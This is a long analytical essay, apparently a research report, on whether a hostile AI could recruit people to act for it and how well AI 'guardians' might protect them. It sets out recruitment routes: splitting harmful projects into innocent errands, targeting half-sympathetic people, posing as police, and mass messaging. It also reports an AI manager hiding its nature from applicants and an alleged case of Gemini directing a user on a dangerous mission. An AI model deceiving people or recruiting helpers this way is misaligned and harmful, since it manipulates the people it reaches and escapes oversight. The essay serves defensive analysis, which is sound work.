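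Learning a job's purpose can change a worker's mind about doing it. In a test described in Futurism's *Boss Moves*, a reporter applied to deliver flowers to the AI company Anthropic for $110, and the poster accepted him almost immediately. The reporter then found out that the delivery was a marketing stunt for an AI startup and stopped replying. A guardian might have the same effect if it could find out what a job was for.

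The listings also fit the idea that an AI would mainly need people for their bodies and identities. Three-quarters of the listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot required someone to act in the physical world, compared with 45 percent of those labelled as coming from a human. YeckehZaare treats this as a hypothesis, because the labels are unreliable and 30 of the 72 agent listings were in one category, research fieldwork. Across all 779 listings, 31 percent asked workers to prove their identity and 24 percent asked them to sign in to, verify or post from an outside account.

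### Abusive jobs, and rules that catch them

Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the abusive listings into six classes: account fraud, impersonation, gathering information about people and places, manipulating social media, getting around login checks, and cheating referral schemes. The six classes contain 35 listings, but they counted 51 abusive ones when testing their screening rules, and they don't explain the difference. Between 12 and 17 percent of all the listings were therefore abusive.

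People applied for these jobs too. One request to create accounts in bulk drew 87 applications and another for help with login codes drew 79, though neither was hidden on a criminal forum. Some applicants may not have understood what they were applying for, and the applications don't show that anyone completed a fraud.

Most of this looks like ordinary human crime. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using the site for fraud, but only suggestive evidence of AI agents using it in ways their owners hadn't approved. They also cite older research that found abusive work in about 30 percent of the jobs on Freelancer.com, where humans did the hiring, so the abuse isn't unique to a site built for AI.

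Simple screening would have caught much of it. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules that flag signs such as requests to communicate off the site or hundreds of places at a very low price. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings (17.2 percent), and only one of the 52 was harmless. This result overstates how well the rules work, because they wrote the rules after labelling the listings and then tested them on the same listings. They also reclassified two borderline cases as abusive after the rules had caught them. A fair test would need new listings, preferably from posters who knew about the rules and had a reason to reword their requests.

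Rules like these would not stop a job that looks innocent. The walk in Porto would pass all seven. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, argues that an agent could divide a harmful project into many small errands and give each to a different worker, so that no worker would see enough to object. The commentary gives no case of this happening, but the possibility is a serious problem for guardians, because a guardian that reads one harmless errand has no more information than the worker does.

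### An AI as hiring manager

A shop in San Francisco provides clearer evidence that an AI can handle the whole hiring process. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses, opened the shop in April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. AI Directory reports that Luna found painters through Yelp, advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time employees. At a café that Andon Labs also runs, an agent advertised for a barista, screened the résumés, held the interviews and made the offers, according to Fortune (2026).

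According to the company, Luna did not tell the shop's applicants that it was an AI. Felix Johnson, one of the two people it hired, told reporters that he had been wary because of AI job scams, but he took the job. "I mean, an AI hired me," he said afterwards, as quoted by Moneywise. The reporter for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found him greeting customers as the store lead.

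Luna had a lot of help that a hostile AI would lack. Andon Labs gave it a company credit card and legally employs both workers, with guaranteed pay. Anyone who checked would have found a real company. Luna also made mistakes, including an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). A hostile AI would first have to get its own company or the use of someone else's, which may take a human helper. Once it had access to a company, hiring more people would be fairly easy.

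A hostile AI would not need a special marketplace to find helpers, either. The painters and shop workers were found through sites that people use every day, and PYMNTS's *Upwork Embeds Freelance Marketplace Inside Top AI Tools* (2026) reports that Upwork, one of the best-known freelance sites, is now available inside leading AI products.

### Talking people into signing

An AI can also get people to act without paying them to do so. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then chatted with an AI that tried to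 get them to sign, while a control group chatted with one about a neutral topic such as recycling. The conversations lasted about seven minutes, and the researchers told the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone.

Participants counted as signing only if they opened a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the campaign and pressed the button. The AI raised the share who did all this by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second, which is about one extra signature for every five conversations. The effect on donations was smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave the campaign's organisation 8 pence more than the control group did, out of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4.

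The AI did not get these signatures mainly by changing people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. Those that shifted opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlations between the two effects (0.05 and 0.18) were not distinguishable from zero. The experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation, because they had so few conditions to compare and all eight strategies raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. But one result supports their interpretation. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the least effective of the eight at getting signatures.

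The AI changed opinions mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who already supported it and had not got round to signing.

If recruitment works the same way, a hostile AI would do better to seek out people who already half agree with it than to convert its opponents. The missing evidence that Buterin's analyzer supplies should help someone whose opinion is at stake, but it may do little for someone who already agrees and only needs a push to act. A guardian might do more good by making that person wait a day, though nobody has tested this.

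### An AI against professional fundraisers

AI also does well against people who persuade for a living. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each of the 2,888 participants had a text conversation with Claude or a canvasser about the charity, or with an AI about something else, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human.

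The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Part of the AI's lead came from people who would have given anyway but gave more after talking to the AI. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. For an AI seeking helpers, the number of people who act would matter more than the total they give, and by that measure the AI tested here had a modest advantage over skilled humans.

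The canvassers also had to type, and they might do better in speech or face to face. Speed seems to explain much of the AI's advantage. In the project's earlier experiments, which measured opinions, champion debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and reply speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

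Participants in those experiments were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up. A guardian that checked claims would add an ability that people evidently lack.

The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the donation participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they found no detectable effect of the earlier conversation. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over 5 to 10 months. An AI that needed someone to look after hidden servers for a year would therefore have to keep in touch with that person, but the fading wouldn't matter to an AI that needed only one task done the same day.

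### From a paid survey to a real recruiter

No participant in these experiments risked anything. Signing a petition is lawful and free, and the donations came out of a bonus the researchers had just given them. Nobody knows how quickly the effect shrinks as the request becomes more expensive, more dangerous or plainly illegal. It could fall to almost nothing for most people while a few still agree. An experiment with a few thousand participants could easily miss a response as rare as 1 in 100,000.

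The participants were also paid about £12 an hour to talk, whereas most people ignore messages from strangers. Both research teams suspect that getting people to engage is a bigger obstacle to AI persuasion than finding the right words, and the canvasser paper adds that platforms' identity checks may keep an AI from reaching its targets.

Susceptibility is therefore the chance that a person engages multiplied by the chance that the conversation then succeeds. Suppose an AI writes to a million strangers and one in 1,000 is willing to talk for ten minutes. If those conversations raised the share of people who sign by 20 percentage points, the AI would gain 200 signatures. If it instead asked for something illegal and succeeded a thousand times less often, it would get 0.2 helpers on average and, by the Poisson calculation, have an 18 percent chance of getting at least one. With ten million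 messages, the average would be 2 and the chance 86 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why people's habit of ignoring strangers is weak protection against a plan that needs one helper. The AI can write to more people unless the platforms stop it.

### When the person is attached to the chatbot

The most disturbing alleged case of a chatbot getting a user to act for it comes from a lawsuit that Joel Gavalas filed against Google in March 2026 over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the suit's allegation that Gemini guided Jonathan on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport. He had come to regard the chatbot as his wife and believed that he had to liberate it.

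The complaint says that in September 2025 Gavalas, armed with knives, went to a storage site near the airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. The robot was to become the chatbot's body, and the companies and places Gemini named were all real, the Miami Herald reports. No truck came. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, he attempted other assignments from the chatbot over the next few days and then killed himself.

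These are a grieving father's allegations, not a court's findings. Even if every detail is accurate, the case does not show an AI carrying out a plan. There was apparently no robot to intercept, and the mission looks more like a fiction that a chatbot and a very unwell man built together. But by this account, the man did arm himself, drive to a place the chatbot had chosen and wait there. A hostile AI with the same hold over someone could have sent him to meet a real truck.

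One lawsuit can't show how often this happens. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and almost none of them ever do anything like this. We also don't know how many people have done a chatbot persona smaller favours that nobody had reason to report.

### Which of the five routes work today?

The best evidence that AI systems can get people to act for them comes from paid work. AI agents have hired painters and shop staff, and strangers on RentAHuman have done odd jobs without knowing what they were for. An AI with money and a plausible company could probably find someone now to set up computers in a rented office, since that is not very different from painting a shop.

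Deception works, at least in mild forms. Luna did not tell applicants that it was an AI, and participants in the petition experiments did not know that their chat partner had instructions to persuade them. In both cases, people acted without knowing something that might have mattered to them. None of this research tested whether an AI can trick someone into doing serious harm, which is a larger step.

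The evidence on persuasion covers easy, lawful acts, mostly by people who were already sympathetic. Those acts are very different from an official leaving a safeguard switched off because he would rather have an AI in government. The evidence on attachment consists of allegations in a lawsuit, which are serious enough to make this route plausible but don't establish it.

The idea that AI systems can pressure people into acting for them is still conjecture. The closest case is the claim in the Gavalas suit that Gemini told Gavalas federal agents were watching him and had followed him home. Even there, the effect of pressure is hard to separate from the effect of his attachment. The lack of a clear case is not very reassuring, since blackmail requires only a secret and a way to send messages.

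In nearly all of these cases, the AI was also acting for a human organisation or user. Andon Labs wanted Luna to hire staff, and researchers told the models to win signatures and donations. Whether an AI could recruit people is a separate question from whether it would do so for its own aims.

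## Who says yes to a recruiter, and how often?

Human recruiters have already persuaded thousands of people, many of them online, to do harmful things for strangers, such as burning warehouses and moving stolen money. These recruits are the best available evidence of who might help a hostile AI do something harmful. The evidence is imperfect because most of the data describe people whom the police or a bank caught, and because recruiters choose whom to ask.

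### Sabotage for hire

Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian intelligence services have paid people across Europe to commit arson, vandalism and bombings. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, tracks these attacks. Its paper *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents up to February 2026 and describes 172 perpetrators. About 95 percent of them had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence.

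Nearly all of them did it for money, often for small sums. Most of those who travelled to another country for an attack received a few hundred euros. The Sun's *£10 for graffiti & £7,000 for MURDER* (2026) gives the range in its headline, and Kinga Redlowska, who co-wrote a report on the payments, told the paper that "sabotage is surprisingly cheap". According to ICCT, recruiters often began with a simple task for a very small sum, then offered more money for more serious work. A guardian that judged each request separately might see nothing wrong with the first few.

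The typical recruit in Europe is a grown man. *Russia's low-level agents* (Schuurman, 2026) covers 145 people, most of them male and in their mid-thirties, with Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians overrepresented. DW reported an average age of 30 in an earlier version of ICCT's data. Only 25 of the 172 perpetrators in ICCT's data were 21 or younger. The largest group came from former Soviet states and had settled elsewhere in Europe. Most of them were in their thirties to fifties and short of money, often because of debt or unemployment.

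In Ukraine, recruits are younger. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia recruits Ukrainian teens for sabotage, Ukraine races to reach them* reports that the country's Security Service, the SBU, arrested more than 700 people for such acts in a year and a half, and that about a quarter were under 18. An SBU spokesman quoted by 112.ua said that 22 percent of the offenders were minors and 55 percent were unemployed. The age difference may have more to do with the work than with who is willing to do it. About half of the perpetrators ICCT studied crossed a border to carry out an attack, which is hard for a 15-year-old, while a Ukrainian teenager may live a short walk from a railway line.

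Recruits varied widely in how much they knew. Vasyl Bohdan, who heads the juvenile prevention department of Ukraine's police, told the Kyiv Independent that most of the recruited children do not understand what is happening. In March 2025, Russian handlers used two boys, aged 15 and 17, to carry a bomb in Ivano-Frankivsk, then detonated it remotely, killing the younger one. A guardian that knew of such cases would have had a very strong argument for persuading those boys to refuse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some adults elsewhere in Europe had no idea they were working for Moscow. But a man who sets fire to a warehouse for cash knows he is committing a crime, even if he doesn't know who is paying him.

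ICCT found a clear pro-Kremlin stance in 26 of the 172, or 15 percent, and all but one of them knew they were acting for Russian intelligence. Some had offered their services unprompted. Fifteen percent is much larger than the one in a hundred used earlier to illustrate why the leak rate might never reach zero. If guardians stopped everyone except a committed 15 percent, a country that would otherwise supply 100 helpers would still supply 15 on average at full coverage, and a plan that needed ten would succeed 93 percent of the time. A hostile AI might attract fewer believers than a state that can draw on a shared language, a diaspora and a war, and a guardian might deter some believers by describing the prison sentence. But the 15 percent excludes everyone who knowingly broke the law just for the money, so the leak rate could easily be higher.

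About 90 percent of the perpetrators ICCT studied acted with at least one other person, and friends were crucial in recruiting the youngest. The earlier calculation treated recruits as independent, so it may have understated the chance of finding five helpers. If helpers came in groups of five, an AI that gains 0.5 helpers on average would have nearly a 10 percent chance of getting five, instead of about 1 in 6,000. In some of the real groups, a handler had found the members separately, so the actual chance is between these two figures.

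One helper may also do several jobs. More than a third of the people in Schuurman's data took part in more than one operation, and over a quarter worked in several countries. Poland's Internal Security Agency says that Russia is now moving from cheap one-time recruits towards "professional" operations that draw on organised crime, which suggests the amateurs were often not good enough. Criminals do not seem hard to hire, since 44 of ICCT's 172 perpetrators already had a criminal record, and a career criminal is unlikely to take a guardian's advice.

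### Lending out a bank account

A money mule moves the proceeds of crime through an account in their own name. A hostile AI would probably want help more like this than like arson, because moving money this way uses a person's legal identity, takes a few minutes and can look harmless.

Mules are mostly young. British banks and other firms recorded more than 13,000 cases linked to muling in the first half of 2026, up 69 percent on a year earlier, according to *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) by Cifas, which runs the national fraud database these firms share. People under 30 made up 57 percent of the cases, and people under 21 made up 17 percent. Arrests show a similar pattern. Cardiff University's *Most money laundering arrests involve people under the age of 30* (2026) reports that police in England and Wales arrested 8,956 adults under 30 for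 money laundering between January 2020 and January 2025, although some of them did far more than lend out an account.

Recruiters ask young people far more often than older people, so a large number of young mules need not mean that young people are more willing. BPFI (2024), the Irish banks' trade association, asked 1,000 adults whether anyone had ever approached them to use their bank account to transfer money. Among those aged 18 to 24, 24 percent said yes, compared with 8 percent of those aged 25 to 34 and 3 percent of those aged 55 and over. Weighting these shares by the size of each age group shows that about 56 percent of the people approached were under 35, although under-35s made up only 27 percent of the sample. So even if every age group accepted at the same rate, more than half of mules would be under 35. The figure for 18-to-24-year-olds comes from only 112 people, and some older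 respondents may have forgotten an approach from years ago.

Young people also seem more willing. In another Irish bank survey, reported by TechCentral.ie, 27 percent of people aged 18 to 24 said they would move money for someone in exchange for a share of it. The question was hypothetical, and some respondents may not have realised they were agreeing to a crime.

Ignorance of the law is one of the best-documented reasons for saying yes. Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues (2026), in *Lived experiences of money muling*, a study for Britain's Home Office, cite a 2024 poll that described three invented cases of muling. Only 18 percent of respondents recognised all three as illegal, including 12 percent of those aged 16 to 24 and 27 percent of those aged 55 to 75. Jeffreson and colleagues also interviewed nine former mules, none of whom had known they were breaking the law. A guardian would be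 very useful here, since even today's chatbots can explain what money laundering is.

Nobody knows what share of mules were deceived in this way. The FBI distinguishes *complicit* mules, who know that the money is illegal, from *witting* ones, who ignore obvious warning signs, and *unwitting* ones, who suspect nothing. The researchers made 159 initial contacts to find nine interviewees. All nine were unwitting, but a person who had knowingly laundered money would have had good reason not to volunteer for a government study. Police data also probably overstate how many mules were deceived, because suspects have good reason to say they did not know.

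Trust seems to matter even more than money. In the survey for the same study, 99 people reported 251 acts of muling, 80 percent of which began with a request from someone they knew, online or offline. The interviewees often thought they were doing a friend or partner a favour. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *How youth become money mules* (2025) describes similar findings by the criminologist Luuk Bekkers, who surveyed more than 3,000 young people and studied 15 police investigations. He concluded that personal contacts remain essential even though social media lets recruiters reach many more people.

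This could be an obstacle for a hostile AI, which has no existing friendships to draw on. It could get round this by befriending people online first, or by having one helper recruit others. A guardian may struggle in such cases, since people accept a warning about a stranger's job offer much more easily than one about their boyfriend. But Jeffreson and colleagues found that talking to a trusted friend or relative was a crucial step in getting people to stop, and that recruiters kept in frequent contact partly to leave mules no time to think. A guardian that people trusted might help in some of the same ways as those friends and relatives.

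Human recruiters also have limited time. The European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* reports that a 2023 police operation across 26 countries identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules for every recruiter. An AI could hold thousands of recruitment conversations at once, including with the kinds of people whom human recruiters don't think worth the effort.

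### Losing money to a stranger and acting for one

A person can lose money to a stranger without doing anything for him, though discussions of vulnerability to AI often begin with elderly victims of fraud, like Branwen's great-aunt. Cifas reports that most victims of identity fraud in Britain are 61 or older, while most money mules in the same database are under 30. Identity fraud is an extreme example, since a thief can open an account in someone's name without the victim doing anything. Being a victim of it is therefore evidence of a good credit record, but not much evidence of being easy to persuade.

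Scams that require the victim to send money are a better test. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has found for years that among people who report a fraud, those in their twenties are more likely to have lost money than those in their seventies, but the older group typically loses more each time. Older people have more savings to lose, so the size of a loss is a poor measure of how easily someone was persuaded. These figures also depend on who files a report.

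An attacker who needs cash should therefore target people with savings, but one who needs a parcel collected should look elsewhere. Age could have opposite effects in the two cases. A retired person may have more money than a student but less interest in earning a quick hundred euros.

The two groups overlap when a fraudster asks for something other than money. Police in Ukraine are investigating 449 cases in which callers posed as officers of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) and accused people of crimes such as financing Russia. Euromaidan Press' *From “easy money” to murder* (2026) reports that recruiters now use the same deception, then offer their targets a way out if they carry out a criminal task. According to the SBU's *SSU warns*, the authorities uncovered dozens of such attempts in 2026. Someone who would never burn a building for money might do it if they believed the SBU had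 ordered it. Some people who pay a fake fine out of fear would probably also obey a fake order, though most fraud victims are not potential saboteurs.

Guardians should be good at stopping this kind of recruitment, because they would only have to check whether the caller works for the security service, and the target would want to know.

### Age and education in an experiment

Crime figures don't separate who receives an offer from who accepts it. An experiment can avoid this problem by showing everyone the same material. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave each of 205 people 40 questions, along with an AI's answer to each question and a short explanation. Ten answers were right. The other 30 were wrong, with explanations that used devices such as citations, statistics or flattery to make the answer convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

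The youngest participants had the most trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Those aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was about 0.6 points among people aged 45 to 64 and 1.07 among those aged 65 and over. Education had a similar effect. The gap was 0.19 points among people without a degree and between 0.5 and 0.6 among those with a bachelor's degree or more. Graduate study added almost nothing to it.

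These results fit with money mules tending to be young, but they are weaker than they look. The group aged 65 and over was small. Participants came from an American university and from Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, where the experiment accepted only people who had completed at least 500 tasks. Older people with that much computer practice are unusual for their age. Fan and colleagues also treated each participant's 40 answers as independent when comparing age and education groups, which makes the differences seem more certain than they are.

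Who counts as vulnerable also depends on the measure. People who strongly trusted AI before the experiment had the largest gap between their ratings of correct and wrong answers, at 1.17 points, so by that measure they were the best judges. Fan and colleagues nevertheless class them among the most vulnerable, because they rated wrong answers higher than other groups did. An attacker would care about the rating of wrong answers, because people who trust a wrong answer can be misled even if they trust correct answers more.

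Knowledge may explain more than age does. Participants trusted wrong answers 1.29 points less than right ones when they said they had relied on what they already knew. The difference was only 0.06 when they said they had relied on the explanation. On the hardest questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. So a well-educated engineer could be quite easy to mislead about a contract or a medical claim. However, these results measure trust in quiz answers, which is very different from agreeing to carry a parcel.

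### The elderly, the poor and the isolated

The people likely to help a hostile AI only partly overlap with the elderly, the poor and the isolated, who are usually listed as needing protection from manipulation.

On present evidence, the elderly are the clearest case of a group wrongly thought easy to recruit. They are rare among money mules and saboteurs, recognise muling as a crime more often than the young do, and did best at spotting wrong answers in Fan and colleagues' experiment. The main doubt is that recruiters seldom ask them, so their rarity may not show that they would refuse. A hostile AI would have no reason to leave them out and might find willing 70-year-olds whom nobody had asked before, especially if it posed as the police.

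Need for money is the best-supported factor. It was the leading motive in the sabotage cases, and Jeffreson and colleagues link unemployment, financial distress and the rising cost of living to muling. In the Irish survey, 9 percent of people in the lower social grades had received an approach, compared with 5 percent in the higher ones, but this again measures who gets offers rather than who accepts them. The SBU's figure of 55 percent unemployed would be more informative alongside the unemployment rate for people of the same age. But most poor people who get such offers presumably turn them down, and ICCT's believers, who were not driven mainly by need, were paid the most.

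Isolation is harder to judge. Professionals who work with mules name loneliness as a risk, and a lonely person may be easier for an AI companion to win over. But most of the saboteurs worked with others, and most of the muling began with a request from someone the mule knew. Isolation may do more harm later, because someone with nobody to talk to is less likely to hear that the job sounds wrong.

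The list omits several groups found among the recruits, including teenagers looking for work, people with criminal records, football hooligans, far-right extremists and refugees with old acquaintances in occupied territory. Some of them share a grievance or cause that a recruiter can use, which fits the finding that AI persuasion mainly moves people to act if they are already sympathetic. In one case, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist chat group and falsely said that people of colour lived in the target house. A programme that gave free guardians to pensioners would reach almost none of these people.

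### Putting a number on susceptibility

Susceptibility is the share of people who agree when a recruiter approaches them. Police and banks count some of the people who agree, because they commit crimes that can be detected, but hardly anyone counts the people who see an offer and ignore it. A few sources give some evidence on both the number who agreed and the number approached, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of several hundred thousand.

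One source is a survey-based report for the International Society of Economic Criminology, which Gould summarises for the University of Surrey. Another, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025), describes a chatbot that Ukrainians can use to report recruiters. The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries* gives the results of an investigation by the news outlet Vot Tak, which counted Telegram advertisements containing hidden offers of sabotage work.

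| Source | Approaches | Acceptances | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gould: UK adults asked to move suspect money | 11% of adults in a year | 7% of adults | 64% |
| The Kyiv Independent: Ukrainian minors | 74 reports plus about 175 arrests | about 175 arrests | 70% |
| Euromaidan Press: Ukrainians of all ages | 5,000 reports plus 600 detentions | 600 detentions | 11% |
| The Insider: Telegram advertisements | 20 million advertisements | 33 court verdicts | 1 in 600,000 |

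*The rates are calculated from each source's counts. For the two Ukrainian rows, approaches are the people who reported a recruiter plus the people whom the authorities caught.*

The 64 percent is almost certainly too high for a message from a stranger. People are more likely to remember a request from a cousin than another spam email, so the survey's 11 percent probably leaves out most of the approaches that failed. Some respondents may also have moved legitimate money, since they were describing transfers that *could* be linked to crime. The survey implies that about 3.7 million British adults acted as mules in a year, whereas Cifas members filed just over 22,000 cases under a new mule category in 2025. Undetected crime must explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

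The two Ukrainian rates mainly reflect how many people report recruiters. Probably few children had done so at the time, since it is hard to believe that 70 percent of approached children agree when only 11 percent of people in general do. The number of children who had contacted the authorities later rose to 260, according to Euromaidan Press, and each new report lowers the apparent rate even if no child has become less willing. Counting recruits who never got caught would raise the estimate, but counting people who deleted the message and told nobody would lower it, probably by much more.

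The Telegram figure has the opposite problem, because it counts messages, not people. One advertisement may appear in a group of 200,000 members, and one person may scroll past the same text every day. Vot Tak found the advertisements in chats in more than 20 countries, but the 33 verdicts that mention recruitment through Telegram all come from Ukrainian courts in 2026. Most of those verdicts came too early to cover crimes that this year's advertisements inspired. The Security Service of Ukraine's *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’* counts more than 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism for 2026. Using that count instead of the verdicts gives one act for every 67,000 advertisements, nine times the rate in the table.

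Even without knowing how many people received an offer, we can get a lower limit on the share who would say yes by dividing the number of known recruits by the whole population. The true share must be at least this large because some people never got an offer. About 30 million people live in the parts of Ukraine that the government controls, and the SBU arrested more than 700 in a year and a half, or about 1 in 43,000. That is the lower limit for spying or sabotage on behalf of a country that is bombing one's own, with a possible life sentence. For money mules in Britain, 22,000 cases among 53 million adults give a lower limit of about 1 in 2,400 in a single year. These rates describe whole campaigns, in which the same person may get many offers, and they hold only if most of those arrested or reported really did it.

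Both floors are above the 1 in 100,000 used in the worked example of coverage, so that example did not exaggerate the risk. If 1 in 43,000 people is susceptible, defenders could leave only about 2,200 people without a guardian and still keep a one-helper plan below a 5 percent chance of success. If 1 in 2,400 is susceptible, they could leave about 120, or about 4,700 if the plan needs five helpers. If the British survey is right and 7 percent of adults will move suspect money in a given year, leaving even one person unprotected would put a one-helper plan above that 5 percent limit, and defenders could leave only 28 people unprotected against a five-helper plan.

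An AI might do worse than these recruiters because they can draw on friends, prisons and a state budget, or it might do better because it can write patiently to everyone in any language. A bank could in principle test how often people say yes by sending a harmless imitation of a mule offer to a random sample of its customers, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails, and counting how many replied, agreed and took the first step. An ethics board might well refuse, because the test would have to deceive people. Until somebody runs such a test, the floors are more trustworthy than any of the rates in the table.

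## Who would be left without a guardian?

Almost nobody has a guardian today, because no company sells the kind that Buterin and Branwen propose. Any estimate of how many people would lack one in the future therefore has to rely on figures for who is online and who uses AI, and assume that people without a chatbot would often lack a guardian too. The risk also depends on whether the people without guardians would be more or less willing than average to help a hostile AI.

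### Who uses AI now

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 American adults by the Pew Research Center. About half (49 percent) use a chatbot at least occasionally, and about a quarter use one every day.

| American adults | Ever use a chatbot | Never use one |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 34% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% | 39% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% | 58% |
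| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 77% |
| Lower income | 41% | 59% |
| Middle income | 49% | 51% |
| Upper income | 66% | 34% |

*Source: Gottfried and colleagues. The last column is 100 minus the one before it.*

More educated people also seem more likely to use AI. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, cites a 2025 Brookings analysis in which 67 percent of American adults with a bachelor's degree had used generative AI for personal purposes, compared with 57 percent of all adults.

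A guardian has to run all the time, so daily chatbot use is probably a closer comparison than occasional use. About three-quarters of American adults would have no guardian if guardians spread only as far as daily chatbot use has, or about half if they spread as far as occasional use. In the example country, where 100 of 10 million people would agree to help a hostile AI, between 51 and about 75 of those 100 would have no guardian.

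Other countries also fall short of full coverage. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates that 42.2 percent of working-age people in the United Kingdom used AI in the first quarter of the year, compared with 31.3 percent in the United States and 31.1 percent in Germany. The American figure is far below Pew's 49 percent, so estimates depend heavily on how use is counted, and comparisons within one source are safer than comparisons between sources. The United Arab Emirates has the highest rate in the world, at 70.1 percent, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*. Average use was 27.5 percent in the Global North and 15.4 percent in the Global South, and the gap was growing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global and more diverse, but poorer countries can still fall further behind as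 that happens. Use can also stop growing in rich countries, as it had in the United States by September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

Scam-call filters are closer to guardians than chatbots are, but Pew did not ask about them. Their use is hard to survey because phone companies and email providers apply many filters without asking, so people may not know whether they have one. Automatic delivery seems to reach more people. Sixty percent of Pew's respondents read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, 11 percentage points more than use a chatbot. A guardian switched on by default on every phone might therefore reach more people than the chatbot figures suggest.

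### No device or connection

*Facts and Figures 2026* (International Telecommunication Union, 2026) estimates that 2 billion people, or 24 percent of the world's population, are offline in 2026, down from a revised 2.1 billion, or 26 percent, in 2025. In high-income countries 93 percent of people use the internet, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries.

About 97 percent of people live within reach of at least a 3G network, so something other than lack of a signal must be keeping at least seven in eight offline people from connecting. Price is one likely reason. In the least developed countries, the median mobile data plan costs 6.1 percent of average income, about three times the usual affordability target of 2 percent.

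People who are offline have no guardian, but a hostile AI that works over the internet mostly can't reach them either, so they add little to its supply of potential helpers. Some can still get a call or a text, though, since 57 percent of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone.

People who are now offline may be at greater risk of recruitment just after they connect. About 200 million more people were online in 2026 than in 2025, presumably most of them with cheap phones and no guardian. If one in 100,000 of them would agree to help a hostile AI, it gained 2,000 potential recruits. At the present pace, bringing everyone online would take one or two decades, so the offline part of the gap in protection will shrink slowly.

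### Cost

In *Guardian Angels*, Branwen aims to design a system that costs more than $1,000 a month as of mid-2026. The first customers would be power users such as chief executives and researchers, who would hardly notice the price if the guardian made them much more productive. Cheaper versions for everyone else would follow.

Gundlach and colleagues, whom Branwen cites, found that algorithms became about three times more efficient per year in 2024–25. If the price of a guardian of fixed quality fell at that rate, $1,000 a month would become $333 after one year and $111 after two. A hundredfold fall, to $10, would take log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years, until the autumn of 2030.

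Ten dollars a month is still too much for many people. Someone who lives on $1,000 a year would spend 12 percent of it on the guardian. To stay within the 2 percent target for mobile data, the guardian would have to cost $1.67 a month, which would take 5.8 years at the same rate. The price could also fall more slowly than the cost of computing, because a guardian company has to pay for security and staff, and Branwen expects it could charge well above its computing costs, as Apple does with phones. Better chips would make the price fall faster.

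The larger problem is that this calculation holds quality fixed. A $10 guardian in 2030 would be as good as a $1,000 one is now, but it would face the attackers of 2030. Their AI gets cheaper at the same rate, so an attacker with an unchanged budget could run a hundred times as much AI of today's quality, or use a much better model. If a guardian needs twice as much computing each year just to keep up, the price of adequate protection falls by a factor of only 1.5 a year and takes 11.4 years to reach $10. If it needs three times as much each year, the price never falls.

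That may be too gloomy, because most of Branwen's $1,000 would pay for work rather than protection. The guardian is supposed to run day and night, supervising other AI agents that do its owner's job. If screening messages took a hundredth of that computing, a guardian that did nothing else could already cost about $10 a month, and Buterin's modest version runs on a laptop. So cost probably won't leave most people in rich countries without a guardian for long. It may leave them with a worse one than executives have, which would raise the leak rate rather than the number of people without a guardian.

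### Skill and language

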